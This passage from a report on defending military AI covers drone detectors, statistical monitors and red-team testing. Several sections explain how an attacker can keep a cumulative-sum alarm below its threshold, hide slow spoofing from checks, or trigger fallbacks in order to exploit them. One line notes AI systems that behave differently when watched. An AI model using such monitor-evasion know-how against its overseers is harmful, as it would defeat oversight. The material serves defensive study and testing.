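Checks are rarely fully independent. Fog, for example, may cause both an image check and a comparison between frames to raise a false alarm on the same harmless detection. In the table below, the second check still has an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, but its errors increasingly coincide with those of the first monitor.

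| Chance that the second check confirms a false alarm | False alarms left per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5 | 46% |
| 5% | 25 | 15% |
| 20% | 100 | 4% |
| 100% | 500 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the second check has no benefit. The unit can estimate this overlap by running both checks on footage from its own training grounds, where it knows nobody has attacked. Multiplying the two advertised false-alarm rates would give only the result in the first row.

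Dependence can also hide an attack completely. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) simulated drones that check their satellite positions against their measured distances from one another. If a spoofer slowly shifts every drone's position by the same amount, all the distances still match. One such check, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged only 1.7% of cases. When the drones compared satellite positions with independent references, detection could reach 100%, but it fell to 17% when the errors in those references were correlated.

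An analysis of each drone's own navigation data detected the same attack in all 20 runs at each speed tested, while the autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm. The analysis also raised a false alarm in one of ten clean runs, too few runs to establish a reliable rate. It used data recorded during the run, so it is better suited to checking a drone after it returns than during flight.

Different sensors don't always provide independent checks. In simulations on 400 road scenes, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) placed the same false object in camera and lidar data and fooled the perception model 85.5% of the time. An attacker on a real road would also have to build and synchronize two physical devices, which the researchers did not attempt.

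An enemy may also attack the monitor's inputs. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that existing guarantees for systems with a monitor and a safe backup assume that the monitor makes no errors or only random ones. But an adversary who controls what the monitor receives can make it fail when it is needed. A monitor that uses the detector's camera is therefore most vulnerable to someone who can dazzle that camera, regardless of the monitor's average error rate.

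### The cumulative-sum alarm for slow changes

Like the position test, other drone monitors that look for sudden jumps can miss a slow drift, as *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small deviations until they are too large to ignore:

$$S = \max(0,\; S_{\text{previous}} + x - b - k)$$

The latest reading is $x$ and the normal level, or baseline, is $b$. The allowance $k$ is how far a reading may exceed the baseline before the sum $S$ starts to rise. The alarm sounds when $S$ reaches the threshold $h$. $S$ cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the alarm once an attack begins.

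Suppose the unit fits a drone with a thermal camera, and its detections disagree with those of the ordinary camera in 2 of every 100 frames normally and in 10 during an attack. The unit sets $k = 4$ and $h = 12$. In normal flight each batch of 100 frames changes the sum by $2 - 2 - 4 = -4$, so it stays at zero. Under attack each batch adds $10 - 2 - 4 = 4$, and the sum rises to 4, 8 and then 12, which sounds the alarm after three batches, or ten seconds at 30 frames a second.

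The table gives the number of batches before the alarm for other settings and for weaker attacks, if the readings stay constant.

| $k$ | $h$ | 10 disagreements per 100 frames | 7 disagreements | 5 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 12 | No alarm |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 24 | No alarm |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

A smaller allowance lets the alarm detect weaker attacks but also makes weather more likely to trigger false alarms. If a patch of fog causes 5 disagreements per 100 frames for one minute, or 18 batches, the setting $k = 2$, $h = 12$ produces a false alarm. Raising $h$ to 24 prevents this but doubles the time needed to detect a real attack. The statistics company SAS advises choosing $k$ and $h$ so that the average time to an alarm is long when nothing is wrong and short after a real change.

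With an allowance of 4, an attacker can keep the sum from steadily rising by holding disagreements to 6 per 100 frames or fewer. Real readings fluctuate, so the sum may still reach the threshold by chance, but that can take a long time. The attacker can avoid detection even more easily if the baseline moves with the attack.

*A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) shows this with a recording from a 2024 Norwegian test event, where a real transmitter gradually shifted a GPS receiver's time by about a millisecond. The receiver still reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better, so its error was roughly 20,000 times larger than it indicated. A cumulative-sum alarm that relied on the receiver's own clock sounded only after the time had shifted by 993 microseconds, almost the full amount, because the clock was following the false signal. Comparing the satellites with one another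 raised the alarm about four minutes before the shift was complete.

This is one recording, and a more precise spoofer might also have passed the comparison between satellites. But it is a good reason to calculate the baseline from flights the enemy could not influence and then freeze it, as with the reference data for query monitors.

### Choosing between delay and false alarms

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten drift detectors on 16 datasets and found that the detectors generally did worst when the drift was gradual. These detectors monitor a model's error rate, so they work only after someone has determined the correct answers. In a preliminary test with gradual drift, the results also varied with the model being monitored.

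| Method | Examples between false alarms | Examples before a change is noticed | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, which compares older and newer data within an adjustable window | 4,400–9,700 | 410–600 | 20–40% |
| Cumulative sum | 29,000–91,000 | 840–2,860 | 30–60% |

If the unit labeled all 50,000 of its daily detections, ADWIN would raise about 5 to 11 false alarms a day at these rates. The cumulative sum would raise between one false alarm every two days and two a day, but it would detect changes more slowly and miss more of them. The unit will label far fewer detections, so both methods would raise fewer false alarms but take many days to detect a change.

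Requiring a monitor to raise no false alarms can make it useless. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several detectors to avoid alarms on data without any change. With this tuning, Page–Hinkley missed every change in one test dataset. DDM and EDDM still raised false alarms at every setting the researchers tried.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor repeats the same test, as the position test does every second. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) therefore recommends limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of operation, and responding before any irreversible harm. In its experiments, the monitors raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack. Live monitoring reduced violations even when the attacker knew the exact rule and could see the monitor's current value. The unit should still keep its thresholds secret,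 but monitoring would still have some value if a captured drone revealed them.

The right compromise depends on what happens during the delay. A drone approaching an obstacle can't wait for three batches, and an unnecessary stop delays it by only a few seconds. The weekly check of the detector can take days, because the unit can keep flying the old version in the meantime.

### What runs on the drone and what waits

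Hatami and colleagues recommend listing a system's computing power, memory, network capacity, energy and log storage before choosing its defenses. On a small drone, a shortage of any of these can rule out a monitor that works well in a laboratory.

Processing time need not be the main obstacle. The part of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor that judges a sequence of frames takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Summarizing the network's activity adds less than a millisecond, but they measured this on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a drone would probably need longer. *PatchBlock* (2026) tests a defense designed for small devices, which finds and suppresses unusual regions in an image before the image reaches the detector. The defense recovered up to 77% of a model's accuracy under strong patch attacks. That is the best case, so the unit would have to measure the benefit on its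 own drones.

Radio capacity is a tighter limit. The best version of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor describes each frame with 1,920 numbers. At four bytes per number and 30 frames a second, sending them would take about 1.8 megabits a second, as much as a modest video stream. The drone should therefore calculate the alarm score onboard and send only the score.

| Where | What to run or keep | Reason |
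|---|---|---|
| On the drone, immediately | Position test, distance limits, camera-quality check | An error can cause a crash before anyone answers |
| On the drone, over seconds or minutes | Agreement between sensors and frames, cumulative sums | A few stored numbers are enough |
| Over the radio, when it works | Alarms, current sums, detector version, one small image per alarm | Short messages get through gaps in the jamming |
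| After landing | Full video around each alarm, random samples, detailed navigation data | Too large to send |
| On the server, over days or weeks | Drift detection, comparison between drones, mission results | Needs many flights and people who know the correct answers |

Alarm recordings can also fill a drone's storage. If it saves 20 seconds of full-quality video around each alarm, 30 alarms in one flight produce ten minutes of video. An enemy could trigger harmless alarms until the drone overwrites the recording of something important. The drone should reserve space for random samples and limit how much any one type of alarm can use.

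Headquarters receives no alarms from a drone in a jammed area, just as it receives none from a drone flying without problems. Regular, numbered status messages let the unit tell the two apart, and they preserve some evidence if the drone never returns. Because an alarm may arrive an hour late, it needs to include the time of the event as well as the time of sending.

If the officers on duty can review only 50 alarms a day and the system makes 50,000 detections a day, the false-alarm rate must stay below 0.1%. The unit should set the alarm threshold to meet this rate and then measure how many attacks the monitor still catches, rather than choose a sensitive setting and expect tired officers to keep up. Leest and colleagues describe how poorly set thresholds cause alert fatigue. They also found that engineers often record the reasons for a monitoring rule only in chat messages or personal notes.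 In a military unit whose staff rotate, the next officer may then turn off an alarm without knowing why it was there.

An operator can judge an alarm more easily if it comes with the image, the last few frames and a plain reason, such as "the thermal camera shows a vehicle here". If it shows only a score, such as 0.83, the operator has to open another program. Alarms that don't require a decision during the flight can wait for the analysts at the server, who have more time and better screens.

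### What NIST's report on monitoring leaves open

In the United States, NIST surveyed the monitoring of deployed AI in 2025 and published the results in March 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists problems but doesn't set requirements. For requirements on continuous monitoring by federal agencies, it refers to memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office.

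The report divides monitoring into six categories, which the reconnaissance unit could apply as follows:

| Category | Example for the unit |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the detector still find launchers? |
| Operations | Are the drones, radio links and servers working? |
| Human factors | Do officers understand the summaries and check them? |
| Security | Is someone attacking or misusing the system? |
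| Compliance | Does its use follow the applicable rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect people beyond the unit? |

The categories help reveal gaps, but an attack may first appear under the wrong one. A patch on a truck looks like a functionality problem, and jamming looks like an operational one. If different teams watch each category, someone has to compare their records. Workshop participants found this difficult even in ordinary companies, because logs are often spread across many systems.

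Participants also reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods. They often didn't know what to measure, how to set baselines and thresholds, or what to do about an anomaly. One participant asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment cut off from outside networks, as is normal for much military work. The only barrier the report lists specifically under security is about AI systems that behave differently when they are being watched. That is a real concern for language models, the report's main focus, but it offers little help to someone protecting a drone's detector from decoys and painted trucks.

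The unit therefore has to set its own numbers and write them down. For the alarm on camera disagreements, the entry could specify a baseline of 2 disagreements per 100 frames from flights over the unit's own training grounds, $k = 4$ and $h = 12$, and no more than one false alarm a week. It should also list the officer who receives the alarm and how long the unit keeps the recordings, and require a new baseline whenever someone replaces a camera or installs a new detector.

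## Telling an attack from a malfunction and keeping the mission going

One afternoon, the cumulative-sum alarm sounds on one of the reconnaissance unit's drones. The thermal camera shows vehicles on the northern road, but the detector finds none in the ordinary camera's images. The enemy may have painted its trucks, the lens may be dirty, or the sun may be shining into it. The drone has to keep flying safely while the officer on duty works out the cause.

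### Five questions about an alarm

The officer can start with the quick checks, which also explain most alarms.

1. Is the sensor faulty? Turning the camera away is a simple test, because a dirty lens spoils every image, whereas a light on the ground affects the camera only while it points that way.
2. Have conditions changed? The officer should look at the weather, the terrain and any recent update. If all the drones start missing trucks an hour after an update, the update is probably at fault, though poisoned footage could have made it so.
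3. Does the error recur with a place, an object or a sender? The drone can fly over the road again from another direction. For the assistant, an analyst can rerun the summary without one sender's reports.
4. Does the error serve the adversary? A detector that misses only fuel trucks helps the enemy more than one that confuses barns with haystacks. This is weak evidence, because people can find a motive for almost any error in a war. Detectors also tend to do worst on rare objects, which are often the valuable ones.
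5. Do other units see it? Drones with the same detector share its flaws, so if they all miss the trucks, the officer can rule out a broken camera but not a software fault. If a unit with a different detector misses them too, the cause is more likely to be on the road.

Finding a fault or a change in the weather makes an attack a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an enemy can dazzle a camera or wait for fog. So the officer should go through all five questions when there is time.

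### Working out the chance of an attack

Suppose the lens is clean, the weather has not changed, and the two cameras disagree only over the northern road. The unit has traced its last 100 alarms to 10 attacks and 90 malfunctions or changes in conditions. The errors were concentrated in one place in 6 of the 10 attacks (60%) and 9 of the 90 other cases (10%), so this pattern is six times as likely in an attack as in a malfunction or change in conditions.

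To update the estimate, the officer multiplies the original odds by this ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if attack})}{P(\text{evidence if no attack})} = \frac{1}{9} \times 6 = \frac{6}{9}$$

Odds of 6 to 9 mean a 40% chance of attack. Counting the past cases gives the same answer, since 6 of the 15 alarms with this pattern were attacks.

More evidence changes the odds in the same way. If a neighboring unit's different detector also misses the trucks, and this is three times as likely under attack, the odds of an attack rise to 18 to 9, a 67% chance. If the officer instead finds a scratch on the lens, which is four times as likely without an attack, the chance falls from 40% to 14%. Multiplying is valid only for separate pieces of evidence. Errors on the northern road and errors on the enemy's supply route count as one piece of evidence if the northern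 road is the supply route.

The base rate of attacks matters as much as the evidence. If attacks caused only 1 alarm in 100, the same pattern would leave the chance of attack below 6%. The unit should estimate the base rate from its own records, but those records probably understate attacks, because staff will have filed some successful ones as malfunctions.

### Acting before the cause is clear

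A 40% chance is enough for some responses and far too little for others. Let $p$ be the chance of attack, $F$ the cost of responding when there is no attack, and $M$ the loss that the response prevents when there is one. Responding is worthwhile if

$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The costs in the table are invented, on a scale where 50 points is roughly the value of a day's reconnaissance.

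| Response | Cost if there is no attack | Loss prevented if there is one | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the recordings and warn nearby units | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Have a person watch the road on live video | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Ground all 20 drones | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Shell the vehicles that only the thermal camera shows | 950 | 50 | 95% |

At 40%, the officer should save the recordings, send the warning and assign someone to watch the road, but should not ground the fleet. Shelling requires near certainty because the warm shapes could be tractors. A commander who ranks these actions before the mission, by how much harm each would do if it were a mistake, will decide faster and more consistently than one who does it during an alarm.

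Some responses are right whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. For example, a drone should stop relying on a camera blinded by ice or by an enemy's light. The cause matters more for the next step, since cleaning the lens will not help against the light.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A malfunction can have the same consequences as an attack. In spring 2026, for example, a chatbot error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, though the public accounts all rest on one CNN investigation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and prompted plans for an operation.

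Four sources told CNN that the US military moved to intercept the Chinese ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were already in the air. The information about the ship's cargo list had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. Officials treated the finished AI-generated report as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. They discovered the error only when they went back to the original data (Perfil, *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, 2026).

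The ship's name and the exact date are not public. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Homeland Security Newswire writes that analysts believed the parts were going to Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a judgment about what might have happened next.

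Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographic data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

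None of these accounts suggests that an adversary caused the chatbot's error. Someone who asked who would benefit from the error might still have suspected an attack, because a clash between the United States and China would have suited Iran in the middle of a war. But whether the error recurs is also relevant, and here it points to a malfunction. One source told CNN that such invented answers had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, as they would if the software were unreliable.

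The cause made no difference to the officers planning the boarding, because the claim about the cargo was false either way. They needed someone to check the claim against the cargo list before the aircraft took off, and they needed a note on the report that a chatbot had produced its main conclusion. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems told CNN that there was no single standard for checking their output. The reconnaissance unit could require an analyst to open the original source of any AI-assisted claim before anyone uses the claim to justify force.

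### Keeping the mission going in a fallback mode

A fallback mode is a reduced way of operating that does not rely on the suspect AI component. Sofia and colleagues describe the aim as graceful degradation, in which the system drops some functions and adjusts its risk tolerance as conditions change instead of failing outright.

Shutting down is often dangerous on a mission, even though it seems cautious. A drone that hovers uses up its battery, and one that lands behind enemy lines gives the enemy a detector to study. A ground vehicle that stops on an exposed road becomes an easy target. If every alarm stops the vehicle, an enemy can stop it by triggering one. At headquarters, switching off the assistant would leave an officer with 200 unread reports an hour before the commander's briefing.

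The unit can plan four less drastic responses.

If a drone's satellite receiver is suspect, the drone can continue with inertial and visual navigation, but it should turn back if it finds no landmark within a set time. It also needs a rule for when to use the receiver again. If one normal reading is enough, a spoofer can stop briefly and then resume the attack. It is safer to wait until the satellite position has matched several landmarks.

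A unit can keep using a suspect AI system by narrowing its task. The drone over the northern road can keep filming and reporting what it finds, while the unit no longer assumes a road is empty when the detector finds nothing there. The assistant can keep sorting reports by place and time, while an officer writes the summary.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian lacked a good fallback of this kind. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, accident investigators found that the changed version would have prevented the crash. A vehicle that cannot tell what an object is can still record that something is moving into its path and brake.

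Handing control to a person works only if there is a radio link, a free operator and enough time. A drone flying at 15 meters a second covers 300 meters while an operator takes 20 seconds to understand the situation, so it must be able to avoid obstacles automatically until the operator takes over. If a fleet has 20 drones and four operators who can each fly one, the other 16 drones need orders they can carry out alone, such as climbing and returning along a route they have already flown.

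**Returning to an earlier model.** Switching back to an earlier version of the detector helps if the latest update caused the error, which the unit can check by running the old version on the same footage. Storing the old version on the drone lets it switch without a radio link, but an enemy who captures the drone then gets both versions.

An enemy who can set off the alarm can also choose when the unit switches to its fallback, which may be easier to attack than the normal mode. For example, if a drone responds to a camera alarm by relying entirely on satellite navigation, an enemy could trigger the alarm with a bright light and then spoof the satellite signal. The unit should therefore practice each fallback mode and look for attacks that become easier in it.

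### Saving the evidence and warning others

Repairs can destroy the evidence of an attack. Restarting a drone clears its working memory, and replacing the detector removes the file that an intruder may have altered. Before doing either, technicians should copy the memory, the model file, the raw sensor data and the logs to storage that nobody can edit, and record who made the copy and when. If the drone has to take off again in ten minutes, they should copy the memory first because it is lost when the power goes off.

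For an incident involving the assistant, the unit needs a record of the exact question, the documents the assistant read, its answer and the model's version. These records would have shown the investigators of the ship incident which chatbot the analyst used. Physical evidence can also help. For example, a close photograph of a truck's markings may show whether the enemy used ordinary stripes or a computed pattern.

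The suspect footage should be quarantined until analysts have labeled it correctly. It then becomes valuable for retraining, because it contains examples that the current detector missed.

A warning to other units should separate what happened from what the unit thinks caused it. "Our current detector missed three striped trucks on the northern road between 2 and 3 p.m.; we think there is a 40% chance the paint caused this" is more useful than "the enemy has defeated our AI". Recipients can check their own footage and lower the estimate if they find a simpler explanation. Each warning should carry an incident number so that headquarters doesn't mistake three forwarded copies for three incidents.

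The unit should send the warning over a channel that does not depend on the suspect system. The unit also has to consider who may be listening, since an enemy who learns that the paint no longer works will change it sooner. Briefly delaying the wider warning may be worthwhile when only one unit is at risk, but hardly when dozens of others rely on the same detector.

### How long detection and correction take

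Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on AI with the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when both sides kept developing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat the enemy's. No device stayed effective for long. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice when one of its devices had been defeated, and to withdraw and replace it.

They apply this lesson to AI with rough estimates for each stage:

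| Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, statistical alarms and how often people make spot checks |
| Developing a software fix, countermeasure or new tactic | Days to weeks |
| Installing a software update | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

The estimates describe a typical sequence and do not come from timed incidents, but they show where the reconnaissance unit can save time. Shortening the installation from six hours to three makes little difference if nobody notices the missed trucks for a month.

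Spot checks are a simple way to notice sooner. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the frames in which the detector finds nothing contains a painted truck. An analyst who checks 100 of these frames at random each day will take about ten days on average to find one, assuming they recognize the truck when they see it. Checking 500 a day cuts that to about two days.

The comparison with radar fails at this stage because operators usually notice jamming but not a truck that the AI system has missed. Decoys are easier to discover than missed objects because they produce detections that someone can investigate. Zhang and colleagues add that an enemy who uses many decoys gives the defender examples for retraining.

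Training is also slow. The drones could have a new detector by evening, but their operators may need weeks to learn which of its outputs to distrust. Replacing hardware takes far longer. Sofia and colleagues contrast AI models that developers can update in hours with military hardware that governments buy in cycles of a decade or more. If a camera is too easy to dazzle, the unit may have to compensate with different tactics for years.

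### Ambiguity, attribution and escalation

Uncertainty about the cause of a failure becomes more dangerous when governments have to respond to the failure. In a September 2026 study for the British Foreign Office, RAND examined how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability, meaning rival states' ability to avoid being drawn into a war or escalating one. RAND used five scenarios to illustrate the possible effects. Such scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is.

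According to RAND, it is hard to tell an ordinary AI failure from an attack, or to establish who is responsible, and this can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. As tools for attacking AI spread, armed groups and other non-state actors could also use them, so there would be more suspects to consider.

Uncertainty about whether an attack occurred adds to uncertainty about who was behind it. If there is a 40% chance that an attack caused a failure, and a 70% chance that a particular country was behind any such attack, the chance that the country caused the failure by attacking is 28%. Attributing an attack to a country would still not establish intent, which also remains unclear for the Ukrainian drones that came down in the Baltic states.

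Time pressure makes such errors more likely. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that military AI may leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. An officer who cannot see why a system recommends a strike will also struggle to judge whether someone has tampered with the system.

The most serious risk RAND describes is that a country could mistake an attack meant to disrupt its conventional operations for an attack on its nuclear forces. This could happen if both forces share command and communication systems, because the attack might accidentally affect nuclear operations too. RAND recommends clear red lines and communication channels with adversaries, and fallback options for the shared systems.

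RAND finds that even the perception of vulnerable AI undermines the credibility of British defense among allies and adversaries. An enemy could exploit this without attacking, by falsely claiming to have poisoned a detector. The unit could test the detector on the protected pictures to address its own commanders' doubts, though good results would not rule out a hidden backdoor.

This conflicts with RAND's advice to share information on incidents with allies, because each warning reveals a weakness. But without a warning, an ally with the same detector would go on missing the same trucks, even if keeping quiet might protect a reputation for a while. The better compromise seems to be to share the technical details with those who use similar systems and keep them from the public. RAND also recommends a review after each significant incident, which would give the unit better starting odds for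 the next alarm.

### Whether attacks on AI favor the offense

RAND suggests that attacks on AI may shift the balance between offense and defense toward offense. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, gives two reasons to think so: attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training it, and making AI more resilient often reduces its performance.

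In a long contest, how much each side must spend to respond to the other's last move matters more than the low cost of a single attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a specific example is easy. That is too optimistic for painted trucks, which may stay hidden from the model until the unit has collected and labeled enough pictures of them to retrain it.

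A simple model makes the comparison clearer. Suppose the defender takes $d$ days to notice a trick and $c$ days to correct the detector. The attacker then needs $r$ days to introduce a new trick. The share of time during which a trick works is

$$\frac{d+c}{d+c+r}$$

If the unit notices new paint in two days and needs a week to correct the detector, while the enemy needs three days to repaint its trucks, the paint works 75% of the time. If the unit takes 60 days to notice, the share rises to 96%. But if the new trick takes 30 days to prepare, as a huge ground pattern might, the share falls to 23% with the original nine-day response. An enemy who prepares the next trick in advance can do better. The enemy's advantage therefore depends on the trick and on how quickly the defender notices it, and the defender partly controls how quickly that happens.

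The word "offense" is also confusing, because the side that attacks an AI system may be defending itself in the wider battle. Russian crews probably painted their supply trucks to protect them from Ukrainian drones, and the transmitters that divert drones near the Baltic protect ports. Interference with sensors and AI would help an invader if it blinded the drones watching a border the night before an assault. The public cases from Ukraine mostly show the defensive use, so they don't support a general claim that such attacks favor the offense.

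## Testing the fielded system with a red team

The reconnaissance unit now has position checks, an assistant with few permissions, monitors and fallback modes. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from other systems, so the unit doesn't know whether they work together on its own drones. It can test this with an AI red team, an authorized group that attacks a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses first. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which follows NIST's definition, a red team should also show what works for the defenders, known as the blue team.

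### Why DARPA started SABER

DARPA created its SABER program to build a red team for military AI. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the risks to battlefield systems were largely unknown because of the lack of demonstrated attacks in operational settings, a gap Bastian also noted.

The Pentagon tests ordinary cybersecurity in six phases, which end with a full simulated attack. In Bastian's slides, the equivalent AI testing stops after the third phase, when testers look for weaknesses in isolation. He also found that the Pentagon had no guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no testing ground for them.

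DARPA's claim needs some qualification, because RAND had already flown a drone over a patched Jeep in the desert, and by 2023 British researchers had tested attacks on an uncrewed naval boat at sea. But according to Bastian, no one had combined physical objects, computed patterns, computer intrusion and electronic warfare in one attack, as a capable enemy might.

### The two exercises

For SABER, companies develop the attacks, a government team carries them out, and other research groups lend AI systems they have already built. In the first exercise, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a drone flies a reconnaissance or strike mission, and the red team tries to make the mission fail.

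Each exercise lasts nine months and has four week-long rounds, in months one, three, six and nine. The team may use only existing tools in the first round, which sets a baseline. Its score should exceed the baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in the later rounds.

Under the solicitation for Bastian's program, the red team gets general information about the system but no access in advance, such as database credentials, backdoors on the sensors or model weights. It has to gain access as part of the attack, a step that Eykholt and colleagues criticized laboratory research for skipping.

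DARPA also plans to compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access, but doesn't explain how white-box tests fit this rule. The organizers may release more information for some runs, or the team may have to steal the weights. Readers of the results need to know which, because only a test that includes the theft shows how hard the whole attack would be.

Several other conditions make the tests more realistic. A person supervises the vehicle, and the red team's effect on that person's decisions also counts. The organizers will vary how conspicuous the attacks are. They will also test poisoned training data, without guaranteeing that the blue team will train on it.

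Bastian argues that the ground vehicle and the drone differ enough for the lessons to apply to new systems. They differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and freedom of movement. But if an attack works on one and fails on the other, it will be hard to tell which difference was responsible.

### No published results by December 2026

No results from either exercise appear to have been published as of early December 2026. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, which would have put the end of the ground exercise around November 2026, but the contracts came later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May.

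If the schedule runs from February, the ground exercise will continue until about February 2027. The lack of results may therefore reflect a late start, secrecy or both. Kitware says its approach uncovers weaknesses that might otherwise stay hidden until deployment, but this describes the company's intention and is not a finding.

### How SABER scores an attack

SABER measures the red team's effectiveness with a single number:

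$$R = \frac{1}{aP + bT + cC}$$

$P$ is the share of performance that remains under attack. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometers an hour normally and 8 under attack, $P$ is 0.4. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ express how much each factor matters and add up to one. A higher $R$ means a more effective attack.

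Suppose a red team tests two attacks. Attack A is quick and cheap but leaves 40% of performance. Attack B leaves only 10% but takes far more time and money. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, attack A scores

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.3$$

| Attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | $R$ with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | $R$ with weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
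|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

If time and cost have equal weights, B overtakes A in the ranking once the weight on performance exceeds 0.7, even though neither attack has changed.

The right weights depend on the enemy. An army that wants to hide hundreds of supply trucks needs something quick and cheap, so A is the greater danger. An army protecting its only long-range missile launcher may accept almost any expense or delay, which makes B more dangerous. Because the ranking depends on the weights, a report should not just name the "most effective attack". It should give the weights and the original measurements, in kilometers per hour, days and dollars, so that readers can recalculate the score for their own enemy. The testers should fix the weights before the test so that they can't choose them to produce a convenient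 ranking.

The score can mislead in other ways. With the first set of weights, a free and instant attack that has no effect scores 2.0, the same as attack B. The red team could also meet its 40% target without doing more damage. If it cut the time and cost of attack A from 0.2 to 0.02 each, $R$ would rise by 43%, but the vehicle would drive as fast as before.

Bastian's slides describe $1/R$ as a proxy for operational security risk, but $1/R$ falls as attacks become more effective, so a low value means a high risk. The slides also list the drone's failure rate as the quantity measured under attack. If $P$ were calculated from that rate, it would rise when more missions fail, and a more effective attack would get a worse score. The solicitation avoids this problem by defining $P$ as performance with the attack divided by performance without it. If an attack cuts a drone's success rate from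 80% to 20%, $P$ is 0.25.

Scores from the two exercises aren't comparable either, because DARPA will set the scales for time and cost separately for each and may change the weights. A low $R$ may also just mean the red team was inexperienced.

### A test plan for the reconnaissance unit

The unit and its red team should first agree on what the team may attack, who can stop a test and who will see the results. Poisoning tests should use a copy of the retraining loop, so that no test footage reaches the detector the unit flies.

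The unit should next choose measures that matter to the mission. It could measure the share of launchers it reports within ten minutes and the hours its analysts lose to false reports, rather than a detector's accuracy on single frames. It should look at several measures together. SABER's average-speed measure, for example, could on its own hide an attack that makes a vehicle drive fast past a hazard it should have stopped for.

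The red team then varies the target, flying height and light. It could use four targets: an ordinary truck, a truck with unfamiliar paint, a truck with a computed patch, and a dummy launcher. With two heights and three kinds of light, this gives 24 combinations, or 120 flights if each is flown five times. The team should fly them in random order, because if it tested the patch only on cloudy days, it might attribute failures to the patch that the clouds caused. The flights with the ordinary truck show how often the drones fail without any attack.

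Simple decoys belong in the test even if the red team would rather try cleverer attacks. Suppose a decoy halves the unit's performance, so $P$ is 0.5, and $T$ and $C$ are only 0.05. With the first set of weights, it scores 3.6, which is higher than attack A.

The test should also cover the monitors and the people who respond to them. Operators should not know which flights include an attack, and the unit should record false alarms on the ordinary flights. Suppose the detector misses the target in 12 of 30 attacked flights, the monitor raises an alarm in 9 of those 12, and the operator responds correctly to 6 of the alarms. The attack succeeds in the remaining 6 flights. A perfect monitor would reduce the number of successful attacks to 4 if operators still handled two-thirds of the alarms correctly. Perfect responses to the existing alarms would reduce the number to 3, so in this case the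 unit should train its operators before buying a better monitor.

The red team should attack the fallback modes too, for instance by jamming the satellite signal and then trying to deceive the visual navigation.

### Repeating the test after each update

A test result applies only to the version tested. In DARPA's list of questions, a bidder refers to vehicles from RACER, an off-road driving program, as the ground target, and DARPA does not correct this in its answer. Developers can now retrain RACER's model in a day instead of weeks, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). Two of SABER's rounds are about three months apart, so such a vehicle could go through many versions between them. The Pentagon may also approve new versions faster, because it is trying out AI agents to automate part of its software authorization process, according to a report relayed by Edwards (2026) in *Cameron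 Stanley*.

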